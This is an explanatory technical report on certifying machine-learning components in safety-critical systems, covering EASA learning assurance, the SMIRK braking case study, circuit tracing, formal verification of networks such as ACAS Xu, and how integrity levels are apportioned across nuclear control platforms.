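A single metric can also mislead an honest team. Suppose version 15 adds 600 pictures of kneeling people to the training data, and the overall detection rate on the validation images rises from 96.9% to 97.2%. The trace records an improvement. If the new version also misses twice as many people lying down, the average hides the loss because few validation images show people in that position. Scores for each class would reveal it, but the team would also need to train each version several times to rule out the effect of the random seed.

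### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that behaviour that comes from data "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". The agency's alternative is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it handles new and disturbed inputs sufficiently well.

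The process looks like a W because a second V, for learning, joins the usual one for the system. For the camera, the engineers would first work down the usual V from SFR-1, the top-level requirement, to HLR-20. They would then write requirements for the images, collect and label them, check them against those requirements, train the network, and test it on independent images. Next they would convert the network to run on the vehicle's computer and show that the conversion had not made it worse. Finally they would return to the usual V and test the detector together with the brake.

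EASA's guidance sets numbered objectives for these steps. Objective LM-04 is to provide a quantified generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network is likely to do on new inputs than on the ones the engineers measured. Such bounds normally assume that the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, so a bound calculated from pictures of staff in orange overalls would not cover a visitor in a grey coat.

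The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers much of the same ground in six stages. The team first decides what the safety case for the component has to cover. It then works through the component's requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, and ends each of those stages with a written argument. Altogether it produces 34 artefacts, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe. The two procedures close their links with similar evidence:

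| Link | Evidence in EASA's learning assurance | Evidence in AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Component requirement to data requirements | Documents showing that the data suit the operating domain | A report justifying the data requirements |
| Data requirements to datasets | Checks for completeness, accuracy and correct labels | Data validation results and a log of how the team generated the data |
| Datasets to trained network | A record of the data and training run behind each version | A development log and the developers' own test results |
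| Component requirement to trained network | Performance on independent data, generalisation bound, robustness tests | Results on verification data that played no part in training |
| Trained network to installed network | A record of the conversion and proof that performance did not fall | Integration tests |
| System requirement to whole system | System verification | Tests in operational scenarios and a log of erroneous behaviour |

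The third row is provenance, and the last three are verification. Only the first two links resemble ordinary traces, because a person wrote both ends and can explain how one follows from the other.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a comparable document for road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under it, engineers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then derive dataset requirements from the component's. They check the datasets, test the trained component, and connect the results to the requirements in an assurance argument. The document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

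### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's AI rules are still proposals. The agency published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. Comments on the first closed in March, but by September 2026 the agency had neither responded to them nor published the second, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June the agency also released for comment a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

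Meanwhile, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing the detailed standard, to be published as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US regulator, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now due by 31 December 2026.

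The draft's scope may matter more than its date. It applies only to networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to Level C, the third most critical of aviation's levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA likewise intends at first to refuse learned components at Levels A and B, and that a component's level is not reduced merely because it is a small part of a larger system. Since a missed detection in the waste store could kill someone, a comparable function on an aircraft would probably belong at Level B or above, which is outside the draft's scope and above the levels at which EASA initially intends to accept learned components.

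The US Federal Aviation Administration has started from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The regulator agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, but the function is only at Level D.

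### SMIRK, a published case

Few companies publish a safety case, so outsiders seldom see how much these traces achieve. One exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for a simulated car. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS throughout its development and released both the software and the safety case. The safety case was large even though they kept the operating domain very small, limiting it to clear daylight, a rural single-lane road, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, and at most one pedestrian.

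SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, the neural network YOLOv5s, which has about 7.5 million parameters, checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, compresses and reconstructs the image, then measures how far the result differs from the original. A large difference suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so SMIRK does not brake. Borg and colleagues added this step to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for a harmless object and endangers its occupants.

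The top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It is split into a requirement to identify pedestrians and a requirement to reject unfamiliar objects, with six further requirements on performance and four on robustness. At the level below, the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and a matrix links these data requirements to the ones above. For example, the requirement to locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres is linked to a requirement for images at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and to three requirements for tight and correct boxes around each person.

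The simulator then generated the images from 4,928 scenarios, 616 for each of eight human figures, and 100 more with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Borg and colleagues gave each figure to only one dataset. The networks trained on a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the tests. The set had 208,884 images, with these results:

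| Measure | Requirement | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the network's box A and the true box B is at least half the area they cover together, or |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5. A poorly drawn box around a real child therefore counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response.

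Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the anomaly detector meets every requirement. But the requirement in the last row is that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, which allows them in 1%, while their results table applies a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate is 2.3%, so it passes the test but fails the requirement as written. The network alone would meet that requirement but has too many false positives. The label correctly links the test to its requirement, but a reader has to follow it and compare the numbers to find the mismatch.

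The 4-second threshold came from an earlier design, and Borg and colleagues checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds, much as the 3 metres in the interlock came from a stopping distance. The 93% figure came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could achieve it and that the system worked in simulation, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions. The hazard analysis contains no justification for allowing 7% of pedestrians to go unidentified.

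### What the averages hid

Borg and colleagues also tested slices of the data separately, and these results are more informative than the totals. One slice contained pedestrians partly out of view at the edge of the image. The network alone missed 165 of these 1,031 pedestrians. With the anomaly detector added, SMIRK missed 226, or 22%. The network alone also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres in the whole verification set, so nearly all of its misses in that range may have been at the edge of the image. The slice contains too few images to have much effect on the overall miss rate, and no requirement set a limit for the slice itself. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour, where the designers of other systems in the car can take account of it.

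Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of missed images of the businesswoman from 74 to 87, out of about 67,600, but raised the number for the construction worker from 54 to 2,600. This is probably because his work clothes differed from the ordinary dress of the three people in the detector's training data. SMIRK still meets its limit for missed pedestrians, but staff in a waste store dress more like the construction worker than the businesswoman.

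The team then tested the complete system in the simulator. It divided the pedestrian scenarios by starting side, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed, which gives 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. The team used a pairwise coverage tool to reduce these to 25. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, so even immediate braking came too late. Repeating the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values caused no further failures.

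The 25 scenarios do not cover every pair, although Borg and colleagues report that they do. Six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list includes 21 of the 30. For example, one scenario has the businesswoman running straight towards the car, but none has the child doing so. SMIRK would probably have braked for the child too, since the network recognised children well at short range. Still, the combination is missing from one of the most careful safety cases available, and an outsider can find the gap only because Borg and colleagues published the whole list.

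### People outside the table

SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so its tests did not have to include people sitting or lying in the road. This is a legitimate way to limit a demonstrator. The transfer vehicle's team could limit its requirements in the same way and remove all six "lying" cells from its table, but people would still sometimes fall over in the aisles. A domain coverage model can also show gaps only in the factors that its developers thought to include. The camera's table has no row for clothing, so every cell could be full even if every image showed orange overalls.

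ISO 21448 requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which is meant to catch such omissions. When a team finds one, it adds the scenario to the known ones and tests it from then on. If the camera missed a visitor in a grey coat during a trial run, the team would add a new factor, new cells and new photographs. The search continues until the team judges that the remaining unknown scenarios are unlikely enough to accept, and that judgement depends heavily on where the team has looked.

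Even a full cell leaves cases untested between its images. If the camera detects a technician who is one-third visible and another who is two-thirds visible, a reviewer has good reason to expect that it will detect one who is half visible. But her only evidence is the detection rate on other images, and she can't confirm the result by reading a line of code, as she could for the interlock. She can still use the traces to find missing cases. If nobody photographed a person lying down in the dim aisle, for example, she can have the team either test that case or keep the vehicle out of the aisle.

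## Tracing requirements to parts inside the network

A reviewer of the interlock can find the line of code that compares the range with 3000 millimetres and read what it does. If a reviewer could find the part of the camera's network that recognises kneeling people, she could examine that part and link it to HLR-20, the requirement to report any person within 3 metres. Aravantinos and Diehl dismissed this idea for single neurons in 2018, though they hoped that research on explaining networks would make new kinds of trace possible. Since then, researchers have become much better at finding parts with a recognisable role. Other researchers try to prove that the whole network meets a requirement, which works well for some networks but not for the camera's.

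### Why a neuron rarely has one job

A whole layer is too large to trace usefully to a requirement, because everything in the image passes through it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of language models, notes that large components play many unrelated roles. Single neurons are sometimes better, and earlier researchers found some in vision networks that seem to represent meaningful visual concepts. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

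One likely cause is superposition. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can spread each concept over several of them. In this tiny invented case, two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Orange clothing | 1 | 0 |
| Human outline | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Drum | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 alone cannot distinguish a human outline from a drum. A later layer can, if it computes a score for each concept by multiplying the two neurons' values by the matching entries in that concept's row of the table and adding the products. When only orange clothing is present, its score is 1 and the other two concepts each score −0.5. When clothing and a drum appear together, the neurons' values add up to 0.5 and −0.87, so clothing and drum each score about 0.5 and the human outline scores −1. If all three concepts appear, as when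 a technician in orange overalls stands beside a drum, the values cancel to zero. The later layer would then receive the same values as for an empty aisle and could not detect the technician.

The scheme therefore works only when few concepts appear at once. Real networks have far more neurons and usually much milder interference, but an inspector who looks at a single neuron has the same problem as with neuron 1.

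### Sparse features and circuits

To undo superposition, researchers train a second, much wider network on the values inside the first. This is a sparse dictionary. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, called a transcoder, it takes the values x that enter a layer and tries to reproduce the layer's output y:

a = JumpReLU(W₁x)

ŷ = W₂a

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the error ‖ŷ − y‖² plus a penalty on active entries in the vector **a**, so only a few entries are active for any one input. The entries of **a** are called features, and many match concepts that people recognise. For the two neurons above, a good dictionary would have three features, one for each concept.

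Circuit tracing then works out how the features affect one another. Ameisen and colleagues replace a large part of the language model with features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones on a particular prompt. This produces a graph from the prompt to the output. They prune the weak connections and test what remains by changing features in the original model. For example, they gave the model the name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the N of its acronym, and asked it to complete the acronym. In the graph, features for each of the last three words led to features for that word's first letter, and these led to the output "DAG".

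The graphs explain much of a model's computation, but far from all of it. A replacement model with 10 million features predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original, a small 18-layer model, on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they add error terms that make the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly. In one representative graph, features and the prompt supplied 80% of the input to the most important points. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because the rest began in error terms that nobody can interpret.

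Pruning a graph leaves more of the network unexplained. In another graph, cutting the number of points from 236 to 55 reduced the first of these measures from 0.87 to 0.70. A researcher looking for a mechanism may accept that loss for a simpler graph, but a safety reviewer has to worry that the unexplained part contains the network's equivalent of the maintenance-key lines, the unrequested code that disabled the brake.

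The method also misses some kinds of computation. It does not explain why a language model attends to one word rather than another, and by default the graph leaves out inactive features, even when the output depends on their suppression. The method may have other gaps when applied to object detectors.

### Four conditions for an internal trace

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in the camera's network that becomes active whenever somebody kneels. Before a reviewer accepts it as the part that meets HLR-20 for kneeling people, she needs evidence that:

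1. The part is necessary, so the network stops detecting kneeling people without it.
2. The part is sufficient, so the network still detects them when everything else is held at fixed values.
3. Both results hold across the whole operating domain, including dim aisles and half-hidden people.
4. Nothing else in the network does the same job.

The fourth condition matters because a reviewer learns little from examining one part if another part can decide the outcome. In the interlock, she can check all four conditions by reading the comparison and searching for other lines of code that set the brake demand.

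Researchers test whether a part is necessary by switching it off. Ameisen and colleagues used their graphs to predict how strongly one feature influences another. They then switched off the earlier feature in each pair and measured the effect, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influence. This makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis still needs its own test. When they changed features in both the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers.

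Even a clean result can mislead. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network also uses this operation to combine all six parts. Equal parts cancel, so the output is x₂. v₁ alone gives the right output, and so do v₂ and v₄ without v₁. But if an engineer switches off any one of the first five parts, the output is wrong for some inputs, so all five would pass the usual test of necessity even though the network needs only one.

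For sufficiency, Hadad and colleagues look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that gives nearly the same output as the whole. They require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z

where f_C is the circuit with all other parts held fixed, f_G is the full network, and δ is the permitted difference. The usual method checks this on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and use a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network, to show that the difference stays within δ throughout the region. They start with the full network and try to remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

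They compared the two methods on small vision networks. The parts were neurons in the networks for handwritten digits and filters in the rest. A filter is a small group of weights applied across the image to detect a pattern.

| Images | Circuits from samples that held throughout the region | Proven circuits that held | Average parts, samples / proof | Average time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
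| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 612 s |
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 180 s |

TaxiNet is the closest of these to a safety function. Fewer than one in ten of its circuits derived from samples passed, so a circuit's match with the network on test images is weak evidence that it will match even on nearly identical images. The proven circuits needed only one more filter on average.

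However, the 100% covers much less than an operating domain. Each region contains only small changes to the pixel values of chosen images, and Hadad and colleagues found a separate circuit for every batch of images. The circuit for a technician kneeling in full light may therefore differ from the circuit for one kneeling in dim light. Sparse features may also vary between similar cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. If "kneeling" is also split across several features, a trace to one of them would miss the others.

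A proven circuit also reproduces the network's mistakes, so if the network misses the kneeling technician, the circuit misses her too. The proof identifies a list of filters but doesn't establish what each one does, so someone still has to connect them to HLR-20.

The fourth condition has received less attention because researchers usually want the smallest circuit, which may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues come closest to addressing it with blocking sets, which are groups of parts such that every faithful circuit must include at least one part from the group. If a single part forms a blocking set, nothing else can replace it. Finding these sets is practical when adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This is not true of the toy network, where v₁ works alone but fails when combined with v₂. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions under which it is true, and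 they searched small networks for blocking sets of up to three parts. They used the results to calculate the smallest size any faithful circuit could have, and some of the circuits they had found were that size.

A reviewer could therefore obtain real evidence on all four conditions for small networks and small regions. For a detector with millions of weights, she would have to rely on experiments with selected images, as she already does when testing the whole network.

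### Modules cut from a trained network

Software engineers have tried the more direct approach of cutting a trained network into modules. Pan and Rajan began this line of work in 2020 with simple networks that sort inputs into classes. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) extends it to networks used for images. The method looks for the section of the network responsible for one output class and turns it into a separate yes-or-no classifier for that class. Dividing the network slightly reduces accuracy. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) does the same for networks that process sequences, such as sentences.

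For a network that sorts objects into people, drums and vehicles, this would give a module for people, and an engineer could link HLR-20 to it. But the transfer vehicle's detector reports only people, so its "person" module would be almost the whole network. Output classes also rarely match the distinctions a safety reviewer cares about, such as whether a person is kneeling or half hidden.

The modules may also overlap. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki, 2021) extracts each module with a mask that selects some of the network's weights, and maximises the number of weights that modules share. Sharing keeps a recombined network small, which suits the paper's aim of reusing modules in new tasks, but it is a disadvantage for tracing because a change to one shared weight could affect several requirements.

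The evidence for these modules is mostly their accuracy after reuse, which is relevant to sufficiency but tells us little about the other three conditions. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) warns that even this accuracy can overstate the modules' quality. One earlier method retrains the combined network after assembling it, which may restore accuracy and hide the poor quality of the modules. The paper's own method encourages modules to form during training. In the paper's comparison, only this method and one of the two methods that extract modules after training kept accuracy close to that of the original network.

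### Requirements written in concepts

Another proposal is to write formal specifications in terms of concepts that people can name, as Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) do in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They give these concepts meaning by mapping between the internal values of a vision network and those of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They then check the specifications against the network, which they demonstrated on an image classifier.

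For the camera, such a specification might be "if 'human limb' is stronger than 'pipe', the detector shall report a person". Someone who knows the store could judge whether this rule is sensible, and it would cover the boot behind a package, which the annotators skipped. But the meaning of "human limb" would come from CLIP, another neural network whose weights nobody can trace, and from a map that may be inaccurate. If CLIP failed to recognise boots in dim light, the specification would have the same gap as the annotations, and a successful check would not reveal it.

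### Proving a requirement of the whole network

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

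Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One advisory is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The others are weak and strong turns to the left and right.

One requirement is that a network shall not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues call it property 3 and write it as follows:

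| Quantity | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Direction of intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Heading of intruder relative to own aircraft | At least 3.10 radians (178°), so nearly opposite |
| Own speed | At least 980 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | At least 960 ft/s |
| Required output | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

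The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within these bounds for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Most of the network is easy to analyse because it consists of multiplications and additions. The difficult part is ReLU, the function applied after each neuron, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a verifier that tried every combination of the two cases would have to check 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

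Reluplex avoids most of that work. It starts with trial values for all the neurons, which may break some of the bounds or ReLU equations, and repairs them one by one. If repeated repairs to a neuron fail, it splits the problem into that neuron's two cases and considers each separately. Each case narrows the possible values elsewhere, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. Any values that satisfy all the bounds and equations are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property holds for every input within the bounds, including those between the entries in the table. Testing can't establish this, however many encounters the testers simulate.

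Reluplex took about eight hours in total to show that Property 3 held for all 42 networks to which it applied. A property about distant, slow intruders held for 41 networks, but the search timed out on the other four. Another search, over a much larger set of inputs, also timed out. Reluplex found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

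Property 2 stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst choice when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later found acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The proof attempt showed that property 2 did not fit the design, which an ordinary trace from that requirement would not have shown.

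A correct proof can also be of little use. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and start at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The property checks that the network gives consistent advice at short range, but safety depends on the advice it gave much earlier.

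Verifying the whole encounter requires modeling the movement of the aircraft and the switches between networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports such an analysis and states its conclusion in the title. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved two other systems safe, but these were simplified examples inspired by early versions of the real ones. SFR-1, the vehicle's top-level requirement, would therefore need its own argument even if every requirement on every network were proved.

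Some recent work gives a probability instead of a "yes" or "no" answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the chance that a network violates a property, and tests the method on ACAS Xu. These bounds would suit a reliability target if engineers can justify their assumptions about how often each input occurs. The paper uses property 2, but describes it as requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the best choice, whereas Katz and colleagues required that it never be the worst. This may be only a slip in the description, but a trace labelled "P2" would not show which requirement was meant.

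### The present scale of verification

Verification tools now attempt much larger problems. These are some of the benchmarks described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on the advice |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Stable, monotonic or within a stated range |
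| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same class after changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value |
| Generator of road images with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Estimated distance close to the requested one |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class after changes to one or more pixels |

Tools have attempted every problem on this list, but some of the networks are easier to verify than their names suggest. The networks in the transformer benchmark have only two or three layers, because transformers are hard to verify, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

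The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, first calculates upper and lower bounds on the values each layer can output. If the final bounds are too wide to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates new bounds for each. Hadad and colleagues used this tool to verify their circuits.

Rounding still causes problems at this scale. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results, and the order of the calculations can change the last digits. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated bounds, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the original bounds exactly. The same problem affects verified networks installed in vehicles, because a result close to the limit may change on the vehicle's computer.

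### Why the camera has no such proof

Even a perfect verifier could not prove HLR-20, because it would need limits on the camera's pixel values and nobody can define a person in those terms. In ACAS Xu, by contrast, "directly ahead and approaching" translates into limits on direction and heading, which are two of the network's inputs.

Engineers can prove only how the network behaves on slight variations of one photograph. If the network detects the kneeling technician in a test image, a verifier might show that it still detects her as long as no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range. This proof covers slight noise. But if she moves her arm, pixels along its edge may change from dark sleeve to pale floor, and the proof doesn't apply to changes that large. A proof of this kind also doesn't show that the network is right. If the network misses her in the photograph, a verifier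 might prove that it misses her in every slightly altered version too.

The road-image benchmark partly avoids this problem. One network generates a picture of the road from five numbers. One number sets the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the other four vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so the requirement that the estimate match the distance set in the input becomes a set of bounds, much as in ACAS Xu.

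The team in the waste store could build a similar generator for people in aisles, with inputs for distance, posture and lighting. A proof would then cover every picture the generator could produce within the chosen limits. But the generator would itself be a learned component, and the proof would not cover anyone missing from its pictures, such as the visitor in a grey coat. The team would have to show that the generator's pictures include everything the camera could capture in the store, and the team has no formal definition of that either.

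## How safety functions are divided among platforms

A neural network that engineers can neither trace to requirements nor prove correct may still be useful in a safety system if other equipment provides most of the protection. Engineers must then decide how much each part should contribute, which they call apportionment. They rank the safety functions by importance, assign them to systems built to a matching standard, and divide the reliability target among those systems. Engineers have done this for decades with conventional equipment, but the numbers can be hard to justify even for that equipment.

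### Categories, classes and platforms

Nuclear engineers rank functions in categories A, B and C, and the systems that perform them in Classes 1, 2 and 3, with A and 1 the most important. Shutting down a reactor is a category A function, so the main system that does it has to be Class 1 and meet the strictest design standards. A backup system may be Class 2. HSE Nuclear Directorate's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, a review of a reactor design by what was then the UK nuclear regulator, explains that British practice judges importance by both what a function does and how reliable it has to be.

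Each system runs on a platform, a family of hardware and system software. Systems often share a platform because this makes them cheaper to buy and maintain. But one flaw in the platform could disable all of them, including systems in different classes.

### Integrity levels and how they combine

IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
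|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions needed at most once a year, and the last column is for functions needed more often or continuously.

Engineers can compare these limits with observed failure rates for hardware, but for software the level mostly determines which development methods the team has to use. A team that follows the SIL 3 methods has good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it has not measured a failure probability.

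If a team develops two sufficiently independent elements with the methods for one level, the standard allows the pair to count as one level higher, but no more. Two SIL 2 elements can therefore make up a SIL 3 function at most, even though multiplying two failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 would give one in a million.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The result is an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Engineers may split a requirement between two parts in these ways:

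| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and QM as 0, every pair adds up to the original level. The standard requires each part to be able to meet the original requirement without the other, and the parts to be sufficiently independent. They are sufficiently independent if an analysis has found no plausible cause that would make both fail, or if safety measures control every such cause. If either requirement is not met, both parts keep the original level. The split leaves the limits on random hardware failures unchanged, so it reduces only how rigorously the team must guard against mistakes in each part.

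Suppose stopping for a person were an ASIL D requirement on the transfer vehicle. The team could split it as D + QM, which would assign the whole requirement to the interlock and give the camera no safety role. If the team chose B + B, it would have to develop the camera's neural network to ASIL B, but Salay and Czarnecki found that many of the methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to neural networks. The rules for splitting a requirement assume that engineers know how to build both parts to the levels they choose.

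### The control systems of the UK EPR

The EPR is a pressurised water reactor that two French companies, EDF and AREVA, proposed to build in Britain. For the UK version they adopted the control and protection systems of Flamanville 3, an EPR in France. The design relied on two computer platforms, Teleperm XS and Siemens SPPA-T2000, which the same company had originally developed. The companies ranked functions by a French scheme, which the table translates into categories A to C:

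| System | Main job | Platform | Category proposed | Category the regulator expected | Class by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system | Shut down the reactor and start safety equipment | Teleperm XS | A | A | 1 |
| Safety automation system | Safety functions, including a second means of shutdown | SPPA-T2000 | B | A | 2 |
| Reactor control, surveillance and limitation system | Main reactor controls | Teleperm XS | C | B | 2 |
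| Process automation system | Other plant controls | SPPA-T2000 | C | B or C | 3 |
| Process information and control system | Operators' main screens and controls | SPPA-T2000 | C | B | 3 |
| Safety information and control system | Operators' back-up panel | Mostly hardwired | B | A | 1 |

On 16 April 2009 the regulator sent the companies a formal list of objections, several of them about links between systems. Less important systems appeared to send commands into the protection system, including permissives, which allow an action, and vetoes, which block one. A wrong veto from a Class 3 system could stop a fault-free protection system from acting. UK practice normally allows signals to travel only from a safety system to systems of lower class. HSE Nuclear Directorate concluded that the links seemed to compromise independence significantly and that the whole arrangement was too complex.

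The reactor's main controls and its protection system both ran on Teleperm XS, so one flaw in the platform could both upset the reactor and prevent its shutdown. The companies had assigned functions to five successive levels of defence, as international guidance recommends, but these levels relied on only two platforms, so the failure of one platform could remove more than one level. The operators also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls, and a manual shutdown command appeared to pass through the Class 3 process automation system.

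The regulator also rejected the reliability claims. The companies claimed failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for the common processing part of Teleperm XS and 1 in 10,000 for that of SPPA-T2000, which multiply to 1 in a billion. Nuclear standards and guidance, including advice to the French regulator, normally allow no better than 1 in 10,000 for a computer-based system. At Sizewell B, an existing British reactor, the claim was 1 in 10,000 for the computerised protection system and 1 in 10 million, for the most frequent faults, when combined with a second system that used no computers. The EPR's combined claim was a hundred times stronger, although both of its systems used computers and, as far as the regulator knew, the developers of SPPA-T2000 had not followed nuclear standards for protection systems.

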